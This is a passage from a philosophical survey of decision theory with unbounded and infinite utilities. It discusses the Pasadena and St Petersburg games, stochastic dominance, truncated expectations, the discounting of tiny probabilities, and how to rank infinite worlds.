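One could make a similar complaint about ordinary expected values, since a one-in-a-million chance of a million has an expected value of 1 and almost always pays nothing. But the standard axioms fix the value of that gamble even if nobody ever repeats it. For the Pasadena game, Easwaran can appeal only to the long run, which gives weaker support than it seems to. On the thousandth play, there is one chance in 8,192 of a payoff above 1,000 in size, enough to move the average by about 1. The chance of such a jump shrinks as play continues, but the chances add up to infinity, so a person who plays forever will almost certainly see her average jump like this again and again. A long series of plays also has no expected utility, and judging it by what will very probably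 happen already means disregarding its improbable results.

Bartha's *Making Do Without Expectations* (2016) proves that some games have no weak expectation. For each positive integer n, his Arroyo game has probability 1/(n² + n) of a gain of n + 1 if n is odd, or a loss of n + 1 if n is even. The payoffs times their probabilities are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4, …, as in the Pasadena game. But the chance of a payoff larger than n in size is 1/n, so n times that chance is always 1, and a weak expectation requires this product to approach 0 as n grows. The alternating St Petersburg game fails the same condition.

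Vallentyne and Lauwers extend Easwaran's rule to infinite values. Suppose a game pays 4ⁿ if the first heads comes on an odd toss n, and costs 2ⁿ/n if it comes on an even one. The gains and losses each add up to infinity, so the game has no expected value, but the gains are so much larger that the average winnings over repeated plays will almost certainly rise above any given finite number and stay there. Vallentyne and Lauwers therefore count the game as infinitely good.

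Vallentyne and Lauwers also combine Easwaran's rule with Colyvan's. This helps when the difference between two options has a weak expectation but no ordinary one. Suppose one ticket pays the winnings of a St Petersburg game, and another pays the same winnings plus the result of a separate Pasadena game. Neither ticket has a finite weak expectation. The difference between them is a Pasadena payoff, which has no ordinary expectation but has a weak expectation of 0.69, so the second ticket is better by that amount. Vallentyne and Lauwers accept that some options remain incomparable. They think their principles are, roughly, the strongest plausible extensions of the standard theory.

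### A better chance of reaching every level

Stochastic dominance compares gambles by their chances of reaching each level of value, without averaging outcomes or comparing them state by state. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Russell illustrates the idea with a card draw in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*. Gamble A wins a scooter if the card is red, and gamble B wins it if the card is a diamond. A does at least as well as B whatever the card, so A is better. If B wins on clubs instead, A does worse than B when a club is drawn, but B's chance of the scooter is still a quarter. Two gambles with the same chances of the same outcomes seem equally good, so A should be better than the second version of B too.

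Under stochastic equivalence, gambles that give the same outcomes the same probabilities are equally good. This principle lets us rank the Altadena game above a Pasadena game that uses a different coin, which relative expectation can't do. But stochastic dominance can't rank the altered Petrograd game above the St Petersburg game, because the altered game's one reduced prize makes it less likely to pay at least 2¹⁰⁰.

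Russell shows that the usual definition fails when some outcomes are incomparable. Inga wants good coffee and a quiet café, and neither is better than the other. The Percolator offers both when it is open, but one time in three it is closed and she loses most of her writing day. Quixote's offers both a third of the time, only coffee a third of the time, and only quiet a third of the time. The Percolator has the higher chance of providing both (2/3 against 1/3), and each café has a 2/3 chance of an outcome at least as good as coffee alone and a 2/3 chance of one at least as good as quiet alone. So by the usual definition the Percolator is at least as good, even if a lost day is terrible. Russell repairs the definition by also comparing the chances of reaching sets of outcomes. Quixote's is certain to provide coffee, quiet or both, while the Percolator has only a 2/3 chance of doing so, so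 the Percolator no longer dominates. Some infinite values require a similar repair. Russell constructs a case with uncountably many levels of heaven and hell, in which the usual definition makes certain damnation at least as good as certain salvation.

The definition works well for gambles with ordinary numerical payoffs, but it ranks few pairs. It doesn't rank the Pasadena game against getting nothing. It doesn't even rank a sure 1 against a 99 per cent chance of 1,000, because the sure payoff has a better chance of reaching 1. Easwaran's *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (2014) therefore treats dominance as only the most basic requirement on preferences and builds a version of expected value theory on it. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) tries to rank more pairs using stochastic dominance alone. He proves that many gambles with higher expected value become stochastically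 dominant given enough uncertainty about how good the world will be regardless of one's choice.

For example, suppose the final value is the result of a choice plus a whole-number background amount that the choice doesn't affect. Zero is the most likely background amount, and each step away from zero multiplies the probability by 0.9. The decision-maker can decline a bet, or accept an even chance of winning 2 or losing 1. Without the background amount, neither option dominates.

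For any level t, winning the bet lifts the total from below t to t or above if the background amount is t − 2 or t − 1. Losing drops the total below t only if the background amount is exactly t. Since winning and losing are equally likely, the bet raises the chance of reaching t if t − 2 and t − 1 together are more probable than t. When t is above zero, t − 1 alone is more probable than t. When t is zero or below, the two amounts together are 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 times as probable as t. The bet therefore raises the chance of reaching every level, so a decision-maker who follows stochastic dominance must accept it. If each step away from zero halved the probability instead, the two amounts together would be only 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75 times as probable as t when t is zero or below, and the bet would not dominate.

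The same background doesn't require her to take long shots. Suppose she loses 1 unless she wins a prize N, which has probability q. For any level t at or below zero, the background amounts from which a win would lift her to t are together less than 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 9 times as probable as t. So however large the prize, she has to take the bet only if 9q > 1 − q, which means q > 0.1. A wider background lowers this threshold, to one in a thousand if each step multiplies the probability by 0.999.

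Tarsney thinks that people who judge their options by the total value of the resulting world can't avoid uncertainty about things their choices don't affect. His theory gives them most of the plausible advice of expected value theory but doesn't require them to pay everything for a St Petersburg ticket. Its reason for that advice is strange, though, because whether a person has to accept a favourable coin toss depends on how unsure she is about things the toss can't affect. Someone with a narrower range of uncertainty is allowed to refuse the same bet.

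### Moving the cut-off outwards

Goodsell's *Decision theory unbound* (2024) develops a theory that ranks every pair of gambles without bounding utility. The theory combines unbounded utility and stochastic dominance with Savage's requirements that preferences be complete and transitive and obey the sure-thing principle. It leaves out the Countable Sure-Thing Principle, which contradicts the other axioms. Goodsell uses truncated expected utility to prove that the remaining axioms are consistent.

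Truncating a gamble at a cut-off t means replacing every payoff above t with t and every payoff below −t with −t. The truncated gamble has a finite expected utility. One gamble counts as at least as good as another if its truncated expected utility is at least as high from some cut-off onwards. The following table gives the truncated expected utilities of four games at three successive cut-offs.

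| Cut-off | St Petersburg | Petrograd | Pasadena | Alternating St Petersburg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 11 | 11.998 | 0.688 | −1/3 |
| 2,048 | 12 | 12.999 | 0.700 | −2/3 |
| 4,096 | 13 | 13.9995 | 0.684 | −1/3 |

The Petrograd game's values stay above the St Petersburg game's, and both eventually exceed every finite amount. The Pasadena game's values approach ln 2, so it is better than a sure 0.6 and worse than a sure 0.8. In the tree, option B's values approach 54.07, and B is better than A. The alternating game's values keep swinging between −1/3 and −2/3, so it is better than a sure −0.7 and worse than a sure −0.3, but this rule doesn't rank it against a sure −1/2.

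The ranking satisfies all of Goodsell's axioms except completeness, and the proof is short.

- If a gamble has finitely many outcomes, a cut-off beyond its largest payoff changes nothing, so the rule agrees with expected utility.
- The truncated value of a mixture is the average of the truncated values of its parts, so the ranking satisfies independence.
- If one gamble stochastically dominates another, it has a higher chance of reaching some level, and its truncated value is higher at every cut-off beyond that level.

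A set of axioms is consistent if some ranking satisfies all of them. To add completeness, Goodsell uses an ultrafilter, which also underlies Ord's hyperreal values. The ultrafilter determines which sets of cut-offs count when the options' truncated values keep switching order as the cut-off changes.

The proof shows that a complete ranking exists, but not that any particular one is correct. An ultrafilter that favours the cut-offs 1,024, 4,096 and every second one after that values the alternating game at −1/3. At those cut-offs, the game with doubled payoffs is worth −4/3 rather than twice −1/3, which is −2/3. Goodsell proves that every complete ranking he builds this way breaks the rule that multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number leaves a ranking unchanged. He needed a different construction to show that his symmetry axioms, which include that rule, are consistent.

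The answers also depend on using equal cut-offs for gains and losses. A symmetric game that pays 2ⁿ or −2ⁿ, each with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, is worth 0 with equal cut-offs. It is worth 5 if the cut-off for gains is always 1,024 times the cut-off for losses, and it is better than every outcome if that ratio grows without limit. All of these rankings satisfy Goodsell's basic axioms, but the symmetry axioms exclude all but the first, because reversing every sign leaves the game unchanged. With one more axiom about limits, the symmetry axioms also imply Colyvan's rule and give the Arroyo game, which has no weak expectation, the value ln 2.

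More surprisingly, Goodsell's rule can rank a game slightly below a sure payoff equal to the game's expected utility. A game that pays n with probability 1/2ⁿ has an expected utility of 2. Its truncated value is 1.998 at a cut-off of 10 and stays below 2 at every finite cut-off, so the rule ranks it slightly below a sure 2. If the rule is changed to ignore differences that shrink to zero, the two options tie. So the axioms neither imply nor exclude the claim that expected utility is the right guide for gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Goodsell argues against adding this claim because, like the Countable Sure-Thing Principle, it involves drawing a conclusion about a whole gamble from infinitely many parts at once. This position is consistent but hard to accept, because many everyday quantities, such as the number of attempts before a success, have no upper limit in the usual models,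 and people who average them don't seem to be making a mistake.

### Equal chances or additive differences

Relative expectation depends on which payoffs occur together, while stochastic dominance depends only on each payoff's probability. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2009 that the ideas behind the two rules conflict if utility is unbounded. Let X be the payoff of a St Petersburg game, and let a separate fair coin toss determine two further payoffs, Y and Z.

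| Separate coin | Y | Z | Y + Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2 | 2X | 2X + 2 |
| Tails | 2X | 2 | 2X + 2 |

Y is a St Petersburg game in which the separate coin is the first toss. Heads pays 2, and tails leads to the doubled game. Z is the same with heads and tails exchanged. By stochastic equivalence, X, Y and Z are equally good.

Suppose a person holds two tickets that each pay X, and she swaps one for Y and the other for Z. If each swap is for something equally good, it seems that neither should make her better or worse off. But she began with 2X and now has 2X + 2, which is 2 more whatever happens. So she can't treat equally distributed gambles as equally good while also valuing each swap by the difference it makes and adding those values together.

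Colyvan's rule avoids the contradiction by not comparing these gambles. Y − X is 2 − X on heads and X on tails, so its expected gains and expected losses are both infinite. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane extend the additive idea to such cases and give up stochastic equivalence. Lauwers and Vallentyne also reject stochastic equivalence when payoffs are unbounded, although weak expectation alone depends only on probabilities and doesn't require them to reject it. Y and Z differ only in which side of a fair coin they reward, so it is natural to treat them alike. If they are equally good, the additive view implies that each is better than X by 1, which is odd because all three offer the same chances of the same prizes.

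Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance as a general rule, as Tarsney and Goodsell do, has to give up additivity instead. On Goodsell's truncation rule, X and Y are exactly equal, but a gamble that pays the difference Y − X is better than nothing because its truncated value approaches 1. The value of swapping X for Y therefore differs from the value of a gamble that pays the difference between them.

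Goodsell thinks additivity is the principle to reject, partly because of what a person would have to know to use it. Suppose she can play a St Petersburg game with a set of coins, or play the same game with a spare coin for the first toss. Stochastic equivalence makes the two options equally good. On the additive view, she has to ask how the spare coin would have landed if she had used it. If it would have landed the same way as the original, the difference between the payoffs is zero. If the two coins are independent, the difference has no expected value. It is hard to see how anyone could find out which is true, or why it should matter. Goodsell also considers a bystander who learns that somebody chose Y rather than X. This doesn't change the probability of any outcome, but on the additive view it could still be good news.

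Additivity is useful because it implies the sure-thing principle, and people who want to maximise total value could use it to ignore the parts of the world they can't affect. Stochastic equivalence, by contrast, seldom applies exactly in real cases. If a coin lands tails with probability 0.501 instead of 0.5, each term in the St Petersburg sum becomes 0.2 per cent larger than the one before, and no real coin is known to be that fair. But Goodsell proves that, given his weakest axioms, the sure-thing principle and a simple form of Colyvan's rule together settle every comparison that additivity settles, so rejecting additivity loses little in practice. Rejecting it also fits the way people use decision trees, because they assume that the probabilities and outcomes on an option's branches are enough to determine how good the option is.

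### Comparisons that the rules leave out

Each rule leaves some comparisons open, and they don't all leave the same ones.

| Comparison | Relative expectation | Weak expectation | Stochastic dominance | Truncated expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altadena and Pasadena, same coin | Altadena | Altadena | Altadena | Altadena |
| Altadena and Pasadena, separate coins | No ranking | Altadena | Altadena | Altadena |
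| Pasadena and a sure 0.5 | No ranking | Pasadena | No ranking | Pasadena |
| Altered Petrograd and St Petersburg, same coin | Petrograd | No ranking | No ranking | Petrograd |
| Alternating St Petersburg and a sure −1/2 | No ranking | No ranking | No ranking | No ranking |

It is easy to accept a theory that leaves the options in the last row unranked, because few people have a firm opinion about that comparison. *Flummoxing expectations* (Wilkinson 2024) argues that existing extensions of expected utility theory also fail to rank some options when the right answer seems obvious. That is a more serious fault, since the theory was extended to account for Altadena's obvious superiority over Pasadena. Wilkinson proposes a further extension, Invariant Value Theory, which ranks the options in his problem cases and meets several other requirements for a good theory.

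However, Invariant Value Theory violates independence. Wilkinson replies that this may not count against it. He proves that no theory can satisfy independence in every case and also meet a certain set of other conditions, which he finds together as plausible as independence. Goodsell's theory satisfies independence for all gambles with finite payoffs, so it must violate at least one of Wilkinson's conditions if they apply to the same gambles.

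The independence axiom is especially important for decision trees. Folding back a tree consists of replacing parts of it with something equally good, and without independence, such a replacement can change the ranking of the whole tree.

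## Ignoring very improbable branches

The St Petersburg game gets its infinite value from results that almost never happen. Heads appears within thirteen tosses more than 99.98 per cent of the time, and without the later prizes the game would be worth only a modest amount. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed leaving such prizes out. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, quotes his view that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls", however much they add to the expectation.

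A decision-maker who ignores very improbable branches picks a probability threshold, removes every outcome below it, and averages the utilities of the rest. Utility can stay unbounded because only finitely many outcomes can have probabilities at or above the threshold.

### Buffon's threshold

In 1777 the naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000. He observed that a healthy man of fifty-six disregards the possibility that he will die within a day, although mortality tables gave odds of only 10,189 to 1 against it. In the St Petersburg game, the first heads comes on toss 13 with a probability of 1/8,192, which is above Buffon's threshold, and on toss 14 with a probability of 1/16,384, which is below it. So thirteen results survive, each adds 1 to the sum, and the game is worth 13. (The surviving probabilities add up to slightly less than 1. Scaling them up to 1 raises the value to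 13.002.)

The mathematician Condorcet preferred a threshold of 1 in 144,768. This was the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, and he thought nobody would worry about it. In 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton put his own threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, and said other people may reasonably choose different ones.

| Threshold | Results kept | Value with prizes of 2ⁿ | Value with prizes of 4ⁿ |
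|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 13 | 13 | 16,382 |
| Condorcet | 17 | 17 | 262,142 |
| Monton | 50 | 50 | about 2.25 quadrillion |

As with a ceiling on utility, the exact threshold hardly matters for the original game but matters enormously when the prizes grow faster.

Buffon's reason for his threshold is weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he infers what people ought to ignore from what they do ignore, which works only if their everyday reactions to risk are rational. Monton instead argues by elimination. According to Kosonen, he thinks we have to limit either large utilities or small probabilities, and he rejects a limit on utility because the welfare of additional people matters however many people there already are. He also thinks giving small probabilities less weight isn't enough, since larger prizes can make up for it. For example, one version of Lara Buchak's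 theory multiplies each additional gain by the square of its probability, so a 1/8 chance gets a weight of 1/64, but prizes that grow fast enough still produce an infinite total.

### Finite precision

Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, argues more generally that for each gamble in each decision, there is some positive probability threshold below which a rational person may ignore outcomes. Decision theory already requires people to ignore outcomes with a probability of zero. Smith argues that nobody has to follow a practical rule with infinite precision, just as nobody has to measure a plank to the last atom, so ignoring outcomes within some margin above zero must still count as following the rule.

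Ignoring very improbable branches also gives the Pasadena game a value, because a sum with finitely many terms has the same total in every order. With Buffon's threshold, the game is worth 0.73. With a threshold of 1 in 5,000, only twelve results remain and the game is worth 0.65.

Hájek criticised the proposal in the same issue of *Mind*. The dispute is partly about how far decision theory should idealise, and whether its norms allow some tolerance, as practical norms do. A carpenter needs tolerance because a ruler has limited precision, but an ideally rational player can know every probability in the St Petersburg game exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia also points out that Smith's principle only permits players to ignore very improbable outcomes, so a player who uses the exact probabilities and pays a fortune for a ticket is not irrational by that principle.

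The comparison with measurement is also weak because an error of a millimetre in a plank has a limited effect on the finished table, whereas leaving out a one-in-a-million outcome can change an option's expected utility by any amount, depending on the outcome's value. A small error in the probabilities guarantees a small error in expected utility only if utility is bounded, and then there is much less need for a threshold.

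### Dividing an outcome

Suppose option A gives 50 for sure. Option B sends out a ship, which brings in 60 if it arrives but has a 1 per cent chance of sinking and losing 10,000. B is worth 59.4 − 100 = −40.6, so A is better. Then divide the sea into 200 squares in which the ship is equally likely to sink, and treat sinking in each square as a separate outcome. Each outcome has a probability of 1 in 20,000, which is below Buffon's threshold. If all 200 are ignored, B is worth 60 and appears better than A, although the voyage is as dangerous as before.

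A pack of cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, so the probability of each order is below any threshold that anyone has proposed, yet every shuffle produces one of them.

Kosonen considers counting outcomes as different only if the decision-maker prefers one to the other. The 200 sinkings then count as one outcome if they are equally bad. But if the cost of salvage varies slightly from square to square, they count as different outcomes again. In the worst case, every possible outcome has a different utility and a negligible probability. The decision-maker could lower the threshold until some outcomes have probabilities above it, but even this fails for a dart that has zero probability of hitting any given point on a board.

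Removing outcomes can also make a worse option look better. In one of Kosonen's examples, a machine draws a number from 1 to 100.

| Number drawn | 1–49 | 50 | 51 | 52–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | 10 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Second lottery | 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The second lottery pays more than the first on 50 and the same on every other number. But a threshold of 0.03 excludes the prize of 100 from both. Once the remaining probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the first lottery is worth 0.5/0.99 × 10, or 5.05, and the second is worth 0.49/0.98 × 10, or 5. The second is worth less because its larger prize on 50 is ignored, which leaves a smaller chance of winning 10.

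One alternative is to ignore improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes, but Kosonen shows that this can make a person's preferences cyclic. Let the threshold be 0.02, and suppose that when she compares two options, she groups numbers that give the same pair of payoffs into one state. P pays 1,000 on the numbers 1 and 2, and nothing otherwise. Q always pays 10. R pays 1,000 on 1, and 1 otherwise.

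- Between P and Q, the numbers 1 and 2 form one state with a probability of 0.02, which is just large enough to count. P is worth 20, so it is better than Q.
- Between Q and R, the number 1 is a separate state with a probability of 0.01. She ignores it, and Q is better because 10 is more than 1.
- Between R and P, 1 and 2 are separate states. She ignores both, and R is better because 1 is more than 0.

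*A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* argues that any procedure for deciding which small probabilities to ignore will either produce cycles like this one or let some tiny chances outweigh everything else, as badly as expected utility does.

### Cutting off the tails

Kosonen's more promising candidate is tail discounting, which comes from Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. The decision-maker orders an option's outcomes from worst to best, removes a total probability equal to the threshold from each end, and averages the rest. If two options tie, she compares their ordinary expected utilities.

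It no longer matters how finely she describes the outcomes. With Buffon's threshold, she cuts off the worst outcomes for the ship, with a total probability of 0.01 per cent, and keeps the remaining 0.99 per cent chance of sinking, so the voyage is worth about −40 however many squares she draws. In Kosonen's pair of lotteries, both options are worth about 5.1 after the cuts, and the tie-breaker correctly favours the second. The St Petersburg game is worth about 13.4.

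However, tail discounting violates independence, because mixing a gamble with something else can push its worst result into the tail. In Kosonen's example, a coin toss wins 1 on heads and loses 1,000,000 on tails. With a threshold of 0.01, declining the toss is better. Now suppose that the choice arises with a probability of 0.02, and that otherwise the person receives 1.

```
Chance point
├── probability 0.98: 1
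└── probability 0.02: choice
    ├── decline: 0
    └── toss the coin: 1 on heads, −1,000,000 on tails
```

| Plan | Loses 1,000,000 | Gets 0 | Gets 1 | Value after the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 0 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.97/0.98 ≈ 0.99 |
| Toss | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |

At the start, the disaster has a probability of exactly 0.01, so it falls entirely within the tail, and tossing is the better plan. Tossing would still be better if the loss were a billion.

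The reversal exposes her to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves a person worse off whatever happens. Suppose she holds the gamble that includes the coin toss, and knows she can exchange the toss for nothing if the choice arises. She foresees that she will do so, so her gamble is worth only 0.99. For a fee of 0.005, a dealer offers to replace it with the same gamble without the chance to back out. That is worth 0.995, so she pays. But she could have had the same gamble for free by keeping hers and tossing the coin, so in every state she is 0.005 worse off than she needed to be.

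She could avoid the fee by making a plan and keeping to it. If the choice arises, though, she must accept an even chance of losing a million in order to win 1, even though she could walk away. Kosonen thinks no earlier resolution could make this reasonable. A defender can reply that the threshold of 0.01 is artificially high, and that with Monton's threshold the plan would look harmless in advance. But a lower threshold only makes the choice less likely to arise, not less bad when it does. Kosonen notes that people with unbounded utilities are open to other money pumps even if they ignore nothing, so the exploitation alone is weaker evidence against tail discounting.

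### One choice or a lifetime of them

The effect of a threshold also depends on whether it is applied to a single act or to a series of acts. Suppose that leaving the guard off a machine saves a worker 1 unit of effort and carries a one in 20,000 chance of an accident as bad as 1,000,000 units of effort. If he applies Buffon's threshold to each use of the machine, he ignores the accident and leaves the guard off. If he does this 20,000 times, he has a 63 per cent chance of at least one accident. Similarly, Buffon's fifty-six-year-old, who ignores his chance of dying today, has about a 3.5 per cent chance of dying within a year if the daily risk stays the same.

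Yoaav Isaacs argued in 2016 that Smith's principle, combined with another that Smith accepts, sometimes leads people to take arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards. According to Kosonen, Smith and Monton both answer that a person should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. That deals with the machine, but it makes the value of one choice depend on how many others the person expects to face. If someone is going to play the St Petersburg game a thousand times, the chance that the first heads comes on toss 23 in at least one game is about 1 in 8,400. Buffon's threshold keeps that result when it is applied to the whole series, so each game is worth about 23 instead of 13. Grouping similar choices also doesn't help with the money pump, because its trades are steps within a single gamble.

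Risks also add up across people. Kosonen imagines someone firing into the air at a crowded celebration. Each bystander enjoys the noise and has a negligible chance of being hit, so firing seems better for each of them, but the bullet will probably hit somebody. Kosonen concludes that anyone who ignores small probabilities must accept that an option can be better for each person but worse overall.

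Kosonen doubts that any threshold would rule out all the objectionable gambles and no others. If the threshold is just below 1 in 2 quadrillion, a chance of exactly 1 in 2 quadrillion still counts in full, so for any finite good you could have for certain, a large enough prize at those odds is better. Making the threshold vague blurs the boundary but doesn't move it far. Beckstead and Thomas argue that every view of tiny probabilities has very unwelcome consequences.

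Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* bases the threshold on the evidence. Evidence is usually too imprecise to give a very improbable outcome a determinate probability, and in such cases there is sometimes good reason to round the probability down to zero. This is a better reason than Buffon's for ignoring a stranger's wild promise. It doesn't justify ignoring the fourteenth toss of a coin we know to be fair, since we know the probability of 1/16,384 as exactly as we know 1/2.

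### A branch with a probability of 0.1

In the first tree, A gave 50, and B gave 60 with probability 0.9 and salvation with probability 0.1. If the chance of salvation is one in a million instead, Buffon's threshold removes that branch, and B is worth 60. But no plausible threshold removes a branch with probability 0.1, so in the original tree B is still infinitely good. The threshold also doesn't remove small differences between large probabilities. In a lexical ordering, increasing the chance of salvation by one in a billion therefore still outweighs every finite good, unless the decision-maker ignores improbable states as well.

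With the threshold, a St Petersburg game on the 0.1 branch has a finite value, but that value depends on when she applies the threshold. If she applies it while valuing the game, before folding back, thirteen results remain and B is worth 54 + 1.3 = 55.3. If she applies it to option B as a whole, each result is ten times less likely, so only nine remain and B is worth about 54.9. If A were worth 55, she would choose B under the first method and A under the second.

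Ignoring very improbable branches removes an indeterminate outcome that has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. A limit on utility can't do this without some bounds on the missing value. Tail discounting is less suited to the problem because it requires ranking the outcomes, and a decision-maker may be unable to rank the indeterminate one against the others. An outcome with a probability of 0.1 is too likely to ignore, so B is still worth 54 + 0.1x, with no value to substitute for x.

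## Leaving the branch without a value

In the recurring tree, option A gives 50 for sure, and option B gives 60 with probability 0.9 and an outcome x with probability 0.1. If a decision-maker can neither limit x nor ignore it, she can leave it without a value and ask which choices she can still make. The answer depends on whether she doesn't know x's value, the value is imprecise, or there is no fact about what it is.

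### Unknown, imprecise and missing values

If x has a value she doesn't know, she can put another chance point at the end of the branch. Suppose she thinks x is −100 with probability 0.5, 0 with probability 0.3 and 400 with probability 0.2. The average is 30, so B is worth 54 + 3 = 57, and she takes it.

Replacing x with its average can work even if x could be any number. A normal distribution centred on 0 covers every number, but very large values are so improbable that the average is still 0. The problem returns when the probabilities of large values shrink too slowly. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, gives the example of the Agnesi game, whose probability density at each value v is 1/(π(1 + v²)). This curve is also symmetrical around 0, but the chance of a value more than 1,000 from 0 is about 1 in 1,600. The possible gains contribute plus infinity to the average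 and the possible losses minus infinity. Someone who counts only the values from −V to V gets 0, however large V is. If she counts the values from −V to 2V instead, the result approaches 0.22 as V grows. Ord gives the distribution a mean of zero by extending the range equally far in both directions. Without a reason to prefer equal limits, she has no average to put in place of x.

An imprecise value is different, because more information might not make it precise. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person finds a military career neither better nor worse than the priesthood. The careers aren't equally good either, because then a slightly higher army salary would make the military career better, and it doesn't. Aumann showed in 1962 that a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences like these. If one option is better than another, every function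 in the set gives it a higher expected utility. If the functions rank two options differently, neither is better.

The decision-maker then folds back the tree once for each function. If the value of x ranges from −100 to 300 across the functions, the value of B ranges from 44 to 84, so B is neither better nor worse than A. Adding 1 to A wouldn't change this.

The philosopher Ruth Chang describes such cases by the set of differences in value that one may reasonably see between two things. If every difference in the set is positive, the first thing is better. If some are positive and some negative, the two are "on a par". If the set is empty, they are incomparable. A decision-maker whose set contains every number can still try each one and look for conclusions that hold for all of them, whereas one whose set is empty has nothing to put into the calculation.

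### Worlds without a total

An outcome can lack a value even when we know everything about it. A world might contain infinitely many good lives, each worth 1, and infinitely many bad lives, each worth −1. Depending on the order of counting, the running total can alternate forever between 1 and 0, rise without limit or fall without limit, like the total for Lauwers and Vallentyne's endless life. Unlike the days of a life, people have no fixed order, so none of these totals is the right one.

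The philosopher Nick Bostrom worried that nobody could make such a world better or worse. If someone helps a finite number of people, the good lives still add up to plus infinity and the bad ones to minus infinity, so the total remains undefined. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, call this problem "infinitarian paralysis" and describe it as a threat to theories that rank outcomes by their total value, such as total utilitarianism.

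But two worlds can be comparable even if neither has a total. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation and risk*, imagines a choice between saving one person from a painful death and saving five others, in an infinite world where everything else stays the same. If each rescue is worth 1, saving the five instead of the one makes a difference of −1 for one person, +1 for each of five people and 0 for everyone else. The differences add up to 4, so saving the five is better. Colyvan's relative expectation theory uses the same method, but with states instead of people. Wilkinson calls the principle Additivity and notes that nearly every theory of infinite worlds accepts it. It ranks two worlds with the same people whenever the differences add up to the same sum, finite or infinite, regardless of the order in which they are added.

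Additivity therefore resolves Bostrom's worry about acts that affect finitely many people, but it doesn't settle cases where infinitely many people gain 1 and infinitely many others lose 1, because the differences have no total either. Ord can rank some of these cases by adding up value outwards from a starting point in space, but he concedes that this needs a privileged starting point, and physical space is widely thought not to have one.

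Comparing worlds person by person also assumes that it matters who has each life. In *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, Hong and Russell (2024) retell a case from Hamkins and Montero in which there is exactly one person at every whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative. If everyone moves up one level, everyone is better off, and Additivity ranks the new world higher. But the new world also has exactly one person at every level, so someone who cares only about how many lives there are at each level has no reason to prefer it.

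### When the worlds are uncertain

Evaluating a tree that ends in infinite worlds requires combining these comparisons with probabilities. Wilkinson discusses a proposal from Arntzenius, Bostrom and Meacham, which averages each person's prospects, then compares the results person by person. Under this proposal, an even chance of everyone getting 2 or everyone getting 0 counts as everyone getting 1.

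He objects with a case in which a new energy source causes permanent pollution. It affects people in groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With probability 1/2ⁿ, each member of the nth group gains 2, earlier groups are unaffected, and each later group loses a total of 1, shared equally among its members. Everyone has a positive expected gain, which is 1 in the first group, 1/4 in the second and 1/16 in the third. But whichever group gains, its total gain is finite, while the later groups' losses add up to infinity. Following the proposal would therefore mean choosing an energy source that is certain to make the world worse.

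Wilkinson reverses the order of the calculation, adding up the differences between people within each possible world before averaging over the chances. By this calculation, the energy source is worse than doing nothing.

Hong and Russell show that the conflict doesn't depend on adding up benefits or averaging over chances. In one of their examples, infinitely many hotel guests form a red team and a blue team. Each team has cohorts of 2, 16, 512, 65,536 and so on, with 2 to the power n² people in the nth. There are two ways of giving out cakes:

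- In One Team Wins, a coin toss selects a team. Someone then tosses another coin until it lands heads, and if this happens on toss n, everyone in the nth cohort of the selected team gets a cake.
- In Both Teams Can Win, only the second coin matters. If it first lands heads on toss n + 1, everyone in the nth cohort of both teams gets a cake. If it lands heads at once, nobody does.

A guest in the nth cohort has the same chance of a cake either way, 1 in 2ⁿ⁺¹. But One Team Wins always gives out more cakes.

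| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes in One Team Wins | 2 | 16 | 512 | 65,536 |
| Cakes in Both Teams Can Win | 0 | 4 | 32 | 1,024 |

The ex ante Pareto principle implies that one prospect is at least as good as another overall if it is at least as good for each person. It therefore implies that the two methods are equally good, while statewise dominance implies that One Team Wins is better. Hong and Russell prove that the two principles are inconsistent given two weak assumptions. One is that benefits to some people can make up for losses to finitely many others. The other is that, for any chance of a benefit, an equal or greater chance of some other benefit would be at least as good for the same person.

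Giving up either assumption has unwelcome consequences. Without the first, either some people count for less than others, or hardly any act is an improvement, since saving a drowning child would not make the world better if the rescuer muddied her shoes. Without the second, a guest may have to prefer a given chance of one cake to twice that chance of a hundred cakes. Wilkinson's method gives up the Pareto principle, so under that method reducing everybody's risk of harm sometimes makes things worse.

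Giving up statewise dominance still seems the worst of these responses for someone solving a decision tree. She uses probabilities because she doesn't know which option will turn out better, but when one option statewise dominates another, she already knows. Hong and Russell also reject this response, but they regard every consistent response as radical.

### How bad the outcome would have to be

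A decision-maker who can't say what x is worth may still know that it is worth at least some definite amount. Break-even analysis finds the value of x at which two options are equally good. If option B reaches x with probability p and otherwise gives 60, its expected value is 60(1 − p) + px. B beats a sure 50 whenever x is above 60 − 10/p.

| Probability of x | B beats a sure 50 if x is above |
|---|---|
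| 1 in 10 | −40 |
| 1 in 100 | −940 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −9,940 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −9,999,940 |

She may be able to judge that x is above −9,999,940 even if she can't judge whether it is above −40. But as before, if x has no lower limit, no probability above zero is low enough to settle the choice.

Wilkinson shows that rough bounds can also be enough for infinite worlds. In his example, one option is a world in which every other person has 1 and the rest have 0. The other is a gamble with an even chance that everyone has 3 or everyone has 0.

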